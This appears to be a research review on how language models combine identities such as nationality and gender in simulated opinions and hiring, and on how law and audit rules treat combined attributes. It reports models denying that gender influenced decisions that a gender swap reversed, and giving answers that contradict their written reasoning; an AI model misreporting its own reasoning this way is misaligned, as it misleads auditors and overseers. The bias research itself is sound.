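For each pair of attributes and each question, the predictions were compared by how closely their direction matched that of the model's actual error. The prediction from one of the two attributes alone was a closer match than the sum in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. The rates for the two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were 79.1% and 77.8%, though they answered only two of the 15 waves.

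Those percentages need calibration. The sum competes against the better of two rivals, so random variation in the answers gives the single attributes an advantage. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the same contest on artificial errors, built from GPT-4o-mini's measured errors and its variation between repeated runs. When the errors truly added, a single attribute still won 40.3% of the time. When only one error was present, a single attribute won 84.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's actual rate was 78.4%, which they converted to a scale from 0 (adding) to 1 (keeping one):

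(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

When each model was calibrated with its own random variation, the eight scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. A third attribute contributed almost nothing. The sum of all three errors performed best in 8% to 10% of comparisons, compared with 67% for additive artificial data and 7% for non-additive artificial data.

Real people's answers were much closer to additive. For them, the test used the difference between a subgroup's answers and the whole population's. The sum won 44.4% of contests, and sampling noise would have limited even a perfectly additive population to 49.3%. For GPT-4o-mini on the same subgroups, the sum won 9.3% of contests, and the limit was 29.7%. Real subgroups also differed more from the population as attributes were added, and their average squared distance from it grew by a factor of 2.5 between one attribute and three.

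### How many identities a model keeps

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also estimated the weight of each attribute's error in the combined error. They found that the two weights typically summed to 0.98 across seven models, with most of the total on one attribute. They describe this as a budget of about one identity for a two-attribute profile. For real subgroups, each weight was 0.95.

That total is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models also make large errors for the average American, and the same error appears in their answers for every profile. This shared error is present once in each single-attribute error and once in the combined error, so the two weights must sum to roughly 1 to reproduce it, even if the model adds the identities perfectly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos limited its influence by checking the cases where the two single-attribute errors pointed in clearly different directions.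 GPT-4o-mini's total was still 1.02, with 82% of it typically on one attribute. This supports their conclusion but covers only about 8% of the contests.

The models kept the stronger attribute, the one with more influence on real opinions, in only 53% to 58% of cases, when chance would give 50% to 52%. They kept gender 12.5 percentage points more often than its real influence would justify, and race 9.5 points less often. If a model chooses this way, the result in the earlier example could be −8 almost as easily as −10.

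Llama 3.1 8B underused race by 10.8 points before its later training, and that training hardly changed the figure. In this model, at least, the underuse seems to come from the original training on text.

### Prompts that ask for both identities

Telling the models to use both identities did not help. This table shows how often a single attribute beat the sum.

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
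|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| Combine both identities | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Reason step by step | 79.0% | 85.5% |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also had models play one person at a time, and in another version read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The single attribute won 75% to 83% of contests in all these conditions. Reversing the order of the attributes left the kept attribute unchanged in 76% of cases for Gemma 2 9B and 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so order alone does not explain which attribute the models kept. The checks on instructions covered only two models and could have missed a prompt that works.

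The contest compares directions, so it can't separate a model that drops an attribute completely from one that gives it a small weight.

### From simulated opinions to decisions about people

Answering a survey as a Black Republican is a different task from assessing one for a job. An employer should want a model to ignore race when it scores applicants, but a model that ignores race in the survey will misrepresent Black Republicans' opinions. The survey prompts also didn't include nationality among their seven attributes, and they contained little about a person except demographic labels, while a job application contains qualifications that can outweigh those labels.

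Experiments on decisions don't show that models generally use one identity and ignore the other. In the GPT-3.5 résumé scores, Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men, and white women scored 0.223 points higher than white men. If the two effects added together, Black women would score 0.080 points lower than white men. If only race or only gender counted, they would score 0.303 points lower or 0.223 points higher. Black women actually scored 0.379 points higher than white men, which matches none of these predictions.

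ChatGPT's salary figures for Mexican workers are also inconclusive, because the average gender gap in the other countries was so small that the prediction is nearly the same with or without it.

If models usually used only one of the two identities when deciding, large interactions should appear wherever both identities have large separate effects. But Rahul and colleagues found few interactions in 13 models. Their audit could have missed models using only one identity in cases where the weaker effect was small.

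The emotion experiment by Kamruzzaman and colleagues deals more directly with nationality, though it also used role-play. Adding a gender to a nationality made the models less accurate about joy and guilt for almost every country. The gender label may have displaced some of what the models associated with the nationality or added an inaccurate stereotype. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

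### Qualifications that count differently by group

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, tested directly whether a label changes the weight a model gives to other facts. They created 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers by combining different skills, experience, daily rates, reputations and names. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used a 10-point scale to score each profile for 16 versions of a project. All prompts were in French.

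On average, names had almost no effect on the score. A woman's name raised it by 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name by 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant. But the gap between Arabic-named and European-named men depended on the rest of the profile. Combining the published estimates gives these gaps.

| Profile | Gap for Arabic-named men |
|---|---|
| Matches the project on every point | −0.026 |
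| Too little experience | +0.045 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.007 |
| Wants remote work for an on-site project | +0.003 |
| No completed projects or badge on the platform | −0.094 |

The model penalised Arabic-named men less than European-named men for inexperience, but more for a missing reputation. These differences partly cancel out, so the average gap does not show them. The model also penalised women more than men for experience in the wrong industry and for charging too little, but less for inexperience and for charging too much.

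These effects are too small to support Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. Inexperience lowered scores by about 2.25 points for European-named men and 2.18 for Arabic-named men. A regression that adds up the effects of each attribute explained 90% of the variation in scores, and a more flexible method that allows interactions explained 93%. The unequal weights are good evidence that a name does not shift every score by the same amount, but they would rarely change who gets the job.

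The evidence that the pattern recurs is weaker. When the model ranked developers side by side, demographic characteristics mattered more than when it scored them separately. In a second occupation, writing content for search engines, a slight average gender gap appeared. Neither result shows that the same qualifications gain or lose weight for the same groups, and the experiment used only one model.

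The design also omits Arabic women because very few developers on the platform have Arabic female names. Without that group, these scores can't show whether ethnicity and gender interact.

### Who holds which position

A gender label can also have opposite effects depending on which person in a prompt it describes. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) wrote Chinese scenarios in which two people propose decisions that serve different values, such as security and independence, and the model has to support one. They changed only the two people's genders, and ran each scenario with the proposals in both orders to cancel any effect of position.

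Across seven models, changing both people from men to women reversed the decision in 5.0% of cases, and swapping a man and a woman between the two roles reversed it in 8.1%. Some of these reversals may reflect sensitivity to any change in wording, but when the swap changed the decision, the models supported the woman's proposal in both versions 69% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

This doesn't require an interaction between the two people's genders. Suppose a proposal gains 2 points of support if a woman makes it. When both people have the same gender, neither has an advantage over the other. When one is a man and the other a woman, swapping their genders shifts the balance by 4 points, because one proposal gains 2 points and the other loses 2. An audit that only compared two men with two women would miss the preference.

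The models reversed their decisions slightly more often when the two values were similar than when they were far apart (6.6% against 5.9%, averaged over all the gender changes). Liu and colleagues infer that gender matters most where a model's preference is weak. A gender effect independent of the values would produce the same result, because a small, constant push changes only close decisions. The preference for women's proposals recurs across models and settings, but the benchmark doesn't show that gender changes how much weight the models give the values.

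The prompt also included a question about whether gender had influenced the decision. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max answered "No Influence" at least 99.8% of the time, and whenever a swap reversed their decision, they gave that answer for at least one of the two versions. Two Llama models chose "Indirect Influence" about 90% of the time. Each prompt contained only one version of the scenario, so a model could not observe the reversal, and its answer is at best a guess about its own behaviour. Including the question may have slightly reduced the effect, since reversals after a swap rose from 5.6% to 7.4% when the researchers removed the question for Qwen3-Max.

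### Chain-of-thought and gender bias

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested whether this reduces gender bias in five open models. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions whose options were a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "unknown", which was always correct. These are the rates of correct answers on two of the sets, with and without reasoning.

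| Model | BBQ, direct | BBQ, reasoning | SocioEconomicQA, direct | SocioEconomicQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.2% | 76.1% | 22.1% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5% | 94.8% | 64.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 92.6% |
| QwQ | 97.2% | 98.8% | 85.1% | 68.1% |

Reasoning helped the two weakest models, but it made QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, much worse on SocioEconomicQA. That dataset came out after the models' training data ended, so Pearman and colleagues suspect that some of the good results on BBQ come from the models' familiarity with its questions.

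They then labelled 257 pieces of written reasoning by hand and trained classifiers to label about 27,000 more. Logically correct reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before answers of "unknown". Sometimes the model chose a biased answer after reasoning that contained no explicit bias, or chose an answer that contradicted its reasoning. An auditor who reads only the reasoning would miss these cases.

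Pearman and colleagues also examined the models' internal processing. In three Qwen-based models, reasoning made attention more evenly balanced between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words. A separate program could still predict the chosen answer from the models' internal states in most of the layers tested. The researchers interpret this as gender bias remaining inside the model, but a model that is about to answer will normally contain information about its choice whether or not it is biased. The models' answers are better evidence that reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias.

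### New stereotypes about invented groups

A label can come to influence a model's decisions even if the model has never seen it before. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring consultant in an invented town. The town's residents belonged to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job opening, chose one applicant from the four groups, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. In every job, applicants from all four groups were equally likely to succeed.

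The models still sorted the groups into different kinds of work, and more strongly than human players did. For example, if an early Aima lawyer succeeds, a model may keep choosing Aima applicants for similar jobs and so get no evidence that the others would have done as well. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 sorted the groups most strongly of the 15 models the researchers tested. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors.

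Since the names had no prior meaning, an audit based on single decisions would find no consistent bias towards any group. The bias develops from feedback, and a different run can favour a different group for the same job. Adding gender to the game could therefore create interactions by chance, though Wu and colleagues did not test this. With four groups and four kinds of job, 40 rounds give an average of 2.5 hires for each combination. Splitting each group into men and women would halve that, and one early success could lead the model to prefer, say, Aima women for one kind of job.

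Researchers tested whether other information about applicants weakens the effect of a group label. In a version about resettling refugees in Canadian cities, they used the names of four very small ethnic groups and gave each candidate a random age and education. Models then sorted people less by ethnicity. Including hair colour and tattoo shape also reduced this sorting, but by a smaller amount. Models seem to explain success and failure partly by whatever facts they have, so the influence of a group label depends on what else the prompt contains.

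Asking the models to be fair had a limited effect. What worked was a bonus for variety, equal to

1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same group for that kind of job)

The first such hire earns an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models spread jobs more evenly than random choice would. The bonus is large, though, since a successful hire earns only one point. Wu and colleagues note that rewarding variety can lower the number of successful hires if groups really differ, for example in education.

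### Combined identities inside a model

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model failed to register an identity or registered it and gave it little weight. Researchers can look for this in activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The interaction contrast works for these as well. If h is the activation for each description, then

h(woman of B) − h(man of B) − h(woman of A) + h(man of A)

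is zero when the two identities simply add. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured this for nationality and gender. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) looks for directions in the activations that correspond to race, and *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats gender and nationality as separate categories.

The closest work on hiring is Fuentes and Mueller's *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026). They found a direction that represents expertise by subtracting the average activation for sentences written by novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from the average for sentences by experts. Three small models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, under names that signalled both race and gender. Pushing the activations of Gemma 2 2B towards expertise raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50% to 75%,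 and pushing them the other way lowered the share to 25%.

The strength of the expertise signal differed significantly between the demographic groups, but hiring rates did not. A test of decisions alone can therefore miss group differences in a model's activations. It is unclear whether those differences matter, because in Llama 3 8B the rejected candidates often had the stronger expertise signal. Fuentes and Mueller did not test whether the effects of race and gender on the signal add up.

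Experiments that combine personality traits give mixed results. Researchers extract a direction for each trait and add both to a model's activations. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding "inventive" and "nervous" together produced scores of 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as the 88.4 and 45.6 that each produced alone. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 171 pairs of traits in one model. The two traits combined constructively in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and the traits disrupted each other in 40. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) also describes earlier evidence on adding such directions as mixed. Because researchers added all of these directions to the activations artificially, the results are only an analogy for how a model processes the words "Colombian woman".

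Some developers design a model to add the effects of separate attributes. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) trains a small module for each attribute value and switches on the ones that match a respondent. This is justified if two attributes are independent among people who give the same answer to a question, because their effects on the logarithm of that answer's probability then add up exactly, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This independence is an assumption about people, and it doesn't show that an ordinary model combines the attributes by adding their effects.

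A clear result in the activations would still need to be linked to the model's decisions, because the effects of nationality and gender can add exactly in the activations and still interact once the model turns them into a yes or no. To test the link, a researcher could calculate the contrast above, subtract it from the activations for women of B and run the hiring prompt again. If this removed the interaction in the decisions, and subtracting a random direction of the same size left it unchanged, that would be good evidence that the model had combined the two identities at that point.

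## What law and audit rules require for combined attributes

Auditors often test one attribute at a time because anti-discrimination laws list protected grounds separately. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, names race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not nationality. The EU's equality directives also omit nationality. They cover racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and courts cannot add to that list (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023, *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*).

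### The four-fifths rule and subgroups

In 1978 five US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted guidelines for checking whether a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on these guidelines give a rule of thumb that the agencies will usually see evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The agencies tell employers to compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but there is "no obligation to make comparisons for subgroups" such as Black women. They reason that a neutral, objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group is unlikely to have one on a subgroup.

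That assumption can fail even when nothing interacts, as these invented selection rates show.

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin A | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Origin B | 52% | 44% | 48% |
| Average | 56% | 48% | |

Women's rate is 86% of men's, and B's rate is 86% of A's, so the procedure passes both comparisons. But the rate for women from B is 73% of the rate for men from A. The agencies did add that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. They also exempted from the yearly check any group that makes up less than 2% of the local labor force, which probably leaves out most nationalities in most places.

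The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office argued that unequal results should create liability only when they reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and the rescission is projected to be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. There was no sign of a final rule by early December.

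Rescission would not change Title VII itself, which Congress amended in 1991 to include liability for unjustified disparate impact. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that this liability is one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring systems accountable, and notes that the Act predates machine scoring of résumés. A requirement to show likely intent would make audits of language models harder to use in court. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, point out that an algorithm itself can't have intent, so a court would have to look for it in the people who built or used the model.

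### National origin, citizenship and nationality

In US law, national origin means the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came. The Supreme Court distinguished it from citizenship in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973). The company rejected Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, for a job as a seamstress because it hired only US citizens. More than 96% of the workers at the division where she applied were of Mexican ancestry. The Court held that Title VII does not forbid discrimination by citizenship, unless a citizenship rule has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

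The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 forbids some citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing, but this protection covers only certain groups, such as US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents. It doesn't cover people on temporary work visas. The EEOC used to remind employers of the 1986 law on its national origin web page but removed that section in late 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination as an Enforcement*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) still warns employers that blanket citizenship preferences may create liability.

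Article 3(2) of the EU's Race Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, as does the EU directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The EU treaties separately protect citizens of EU countries. For example, Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids nationality discrimination between workers from member states, so an employer in Germany can't reject a Spanish applicant for being Spanish. A Colombian applicant can't rely on that article, but other EU laws give some non-EU nationals equal treatment, depending on their residence status.

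A non-EU applicant could argue that nationality stood in for ethnic origin, but this is hard to prove. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded extra identification from a Danish citizen because he had been born in Bosnia. The EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

An audit prompt such as "the applicant is Colombian" could refer to ancestry, birthplace or citizenship, and a different rule might apply to each. Auditors who want to use the result as legal evidence should state which one they are testing.

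### A claim by women of one nationality

In the earlier example of an interaction, a model approves 60% of men and 55% of women from country A, and 50% of men and 35% of women from country B. Women from B could compare themselves with men from B, which gives a 15-point gap between the sexes, or with women from A, which gives a 20-point gap between nationalities. The 20-point gap may fall outside the law if the model responds to citizenship.

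A gap between men and women of the same citizenship may support a stronger legal claim than a larger gap between citizenships. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company hired men with preschool children but refused to hire women who had them. At least three quarters of the people it hired for the job were women, so comparing all men with all women would have shown no bias against women. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VII does not allow a separate hiring policy for each sex unless the employer can show that the job requires it. Title VII does not list either having young children or citizenship as a protected ground. By the same reasoning, a model that rejects Colombian women because of their citizenship but accepts comparable Colombian men should count as discriminating by sex. EU law against sex discrimination should support a similar argument, because it protects women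 of every nationality.

American enforcement policy also recognises combined claims, despite the *DeGraffenreid* ruling. The EEOC (2016) covers intersectional discrimination in its guidance on national origin. In a passage reprinted in *What Is National Origin*, the agency explains that Title VII protects Asian women even if the employer has not discriminated against Asian men or non-Asian women. The guidance was still in effect in December 2025, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. Xiang and Raji note that US law covers majority and minority groups alike, so men of one national origin could bring the same kind of claim.

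The Court of Justice has been less receptive. In *Parris* (2016), an Irish pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris was over 60 when Ireland first recognised same-sex partnerships, so he could not have qualified. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that combining the two grounds could not create discrimination that neither established alone.

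This rule is hardest on a group whose disadvantage comes entirely from an interaction. Women from B can point to at least one average gap if two biases add up, but if opposite gaps cancel, neither the nationality averages nor the gender averages differ, and a court that examines only averages will find no disadvantage. A claim of direct discrimination may still succeed, because it concerns how the employer treated a particular woman compared with a man in the same position.

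### Rules that name combinations

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, does require auditors to look at combinations. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent bias audit done within the year before use and publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, such as Asian women. (For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median.)

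The categories in Local Law 144 audits do not include nationality or national origin. The categories come from a federal reporting form, which counts people with origins in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa as White. A Moroccan woman and a Swiss woman therefore belong to the same cell unless one of them identifies as Hispanic, and the audit can't detect whether a model treats them differently. The form may disappear, since the EEOC has proposed ending this reporting, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. Local Law 144 does not require a test for interactions between attributes or set a pass mark, and it lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

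The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 7, 2026, defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. The other grounds come from the two directives that exclude nationality, so the definition covers women of one ethnic origin but not women of one nationality as such. The directive concerns pay rather than hiring decisions, and its definition does not oblige employers to collect data on any ground other than sex. National laws can go further, and Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi point to a 2022 Spanish law that explicitly covers intersectional discrimination.

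The EU's AI Act treats systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help to decide asylum and visa applications as high-risk. Their providers must examine the data used to train and test them for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The Act doesn't specify which combinations of attributes to check. EU discrimination law has a gap in its protection of non-EU nationals, so the check for prohibited discrimination has the same gap, although the check for harm to fundamental rights is broader.

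These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and migration, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Legal categories and statistical interactions

Legal scholars also distinguish between disadvantages that add up and disadvantages specific to a combination, but their categories don't match the statistical ones exactly. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi call discrimination cumulative if each ground produces a disadvantage that can be identified separately. Their example is a minimum height for security jobs, which excludes more women than men and more people of some nationalities than others. They call discrimination intersectional if the grounds can't be separated, as when a headscarf ban affects Muslim women. A court that examines each ground separately can deal with cumulative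 discrimination, though it may understate the harm, but it tends to miss intersectional discrimination.

The height rule would count as cumulative in law, but it can produce a large interaction in selection rates. Suppose the minimum is 165 cm, and heights within each group have a standard deviation of 7 cm.

| | Average height | Share who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Men of A | 180 cm | 98% |
| Men of B | 173 cm | 87% |
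| Women of A | 167 cm | 61% |
| Women of B | 160 cm | 24% |

The effects on height add exactly, but adding the effects on the share who qualify gives a prediction of 50% for women of B. The actual share is 24%, so the interaction is −26 points. A significant interaction therefore doesn't prove that a court would call the discrimination intersectional.

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, translate the legal ideas into statistical definitions.

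| Type of discrimination | Average gaps | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | Gender or race, but not both | No |
| Multiple | Gender and race | No |
| Intersectional | Neither | Yes |
| Compounded | Gender and race | Yes |

This definition of "intersectional" is very narrow because it covers only gaps that cancel completely. The EEOC's example of Asian women does not include that condition.

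Kanubala and Valera then tested whether common measures of intersectional fairness can tell these types apart. They invented five sets of 10,000 loan applications, one for each type and one without bias. Each applicant had a gender, race, education, income and savings. In the set with multiple discrimination, gender and race had separate effects of 0.85 and 0.90 in the formula for the loan decision. In the intersectional set, only their combination had an effect, of 2.00.

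Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the decisions. One was the rule from Kearns and colleagues, which weights each group's gap by the group's size, and the others compared approval rates as ratios. On all four, scores were highest for compounded discrimination, followed by multiple discrimination and then intersectional discrimination. Scores rose when the researchers strengthened either the separate effects or the interaction. They conclude that the measures respond more to additive bias than to interactions and can't distinguish the two.

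The formula for the intersectional dataset changes the decision only for Black women, but this also creates average gaps between women and men and between Black and white applicants, which is compounded discrimination by the paper's own definition. The researchers also rescaled each measure so that its lowest score across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1, so the near-zero scores for the unbiased data are weak evidence that the measures avoid false alarms.

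The conclusion that the measures can't identify an interaction is still correct, and four approval rates are enough to demonstrate it.

| | Two effects that add | One group treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Men of A | 60% | 60% |
| Women of A | 50% | 60% |
| Men of B | 50% | 60% |
| Women of B | 40% | 40% |
| 1 − lowest rate / highest rate | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Largest size-weighted gap | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
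| Interaction | 0 | −20 points |

Both models score the same on the ratio measure. The model with the interaction scores higher on the size-weighted measure, which is the reverse of the ranking in the experiment. That ranking therefore isn't a general rule, because which type of bias scores higher depends on the measure and the sizes of the effects.

### Whether a claim should require an interaction

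Kanubala and Valera want measures that isolate the interaction, partly because auditors who don't know the source of a disparity may choose the wrong remedy. That supports estimating interactions, but it is a weak reason for requiring one to establish liability. In the table of selection rates that passed both four-fifths comparisons, the rate for women from B is 16 percentage points lower than for men from A, and the interaction is zero. If the law required an interaction, these women would have no combined claim, and the nationality and gender gaps might each be too small to support a separate claim.

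Such a requirement would also favour defendants with little data. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes thousands of decisions for one job, and few employers make that many. Most claims would therefore fail because the estimate was too uncertain, even if the interaction was real.

When an audit checks every combination for a disparity, a fair model can fail by chance. Suppose an audit covers 25 nationalities and two genders, with 100 applicants in each of the 50 cells, and the model approves half of every group in the long run. The highest observed rate will typically be about 61% and the lowest about 39%, a ratio of 0.63, so the model would fail the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants per cell, the ratio rises to about 0.87 and the model would normally pass, but the audit then needs 50,000 decisions.

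The better rule is to require a reliable disparity for a claim and to use the interaction to explain that disparity. Regulators could limit false findings by naming the combinations to test in advance, setting a minimum sample size and correcting for the number of tests.

Different legal questions call for different tests.

| Legal question | Test | Is an interaction necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model disadvantage women, or people of one national origin, as a whole? | Single-attribute comparison of selection rates | No |
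| Does it select women of one origin less often than other groups? | Comparison of all cells, with a correction for multiple tests | No |
| Would it have treated this woman differently if she were a man of the same nationality? | Counterfactual set with only the gender changed | No |
| Do women of one nationality face a disadvantage beyond the two separate effects? | Comparison with the additive prediction | Yes |

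None of these tests settles a case, because under the traditional American approach, as Xiang and Raji explain, an unequal outcome is only the first step in a disparate impact claim. The employer can then argue that its procedure serves a legitimate business need, and the applicant can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need equally well.

Correcting the disparity can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because no Black firefighters would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination. Some researchers conclude that the law may also forbid correcting an algorithm's results. Other scholars read the ruling more narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam. Adding points for every woman from B would be harder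 to defend than changing the model or the prompt before anyone applies.
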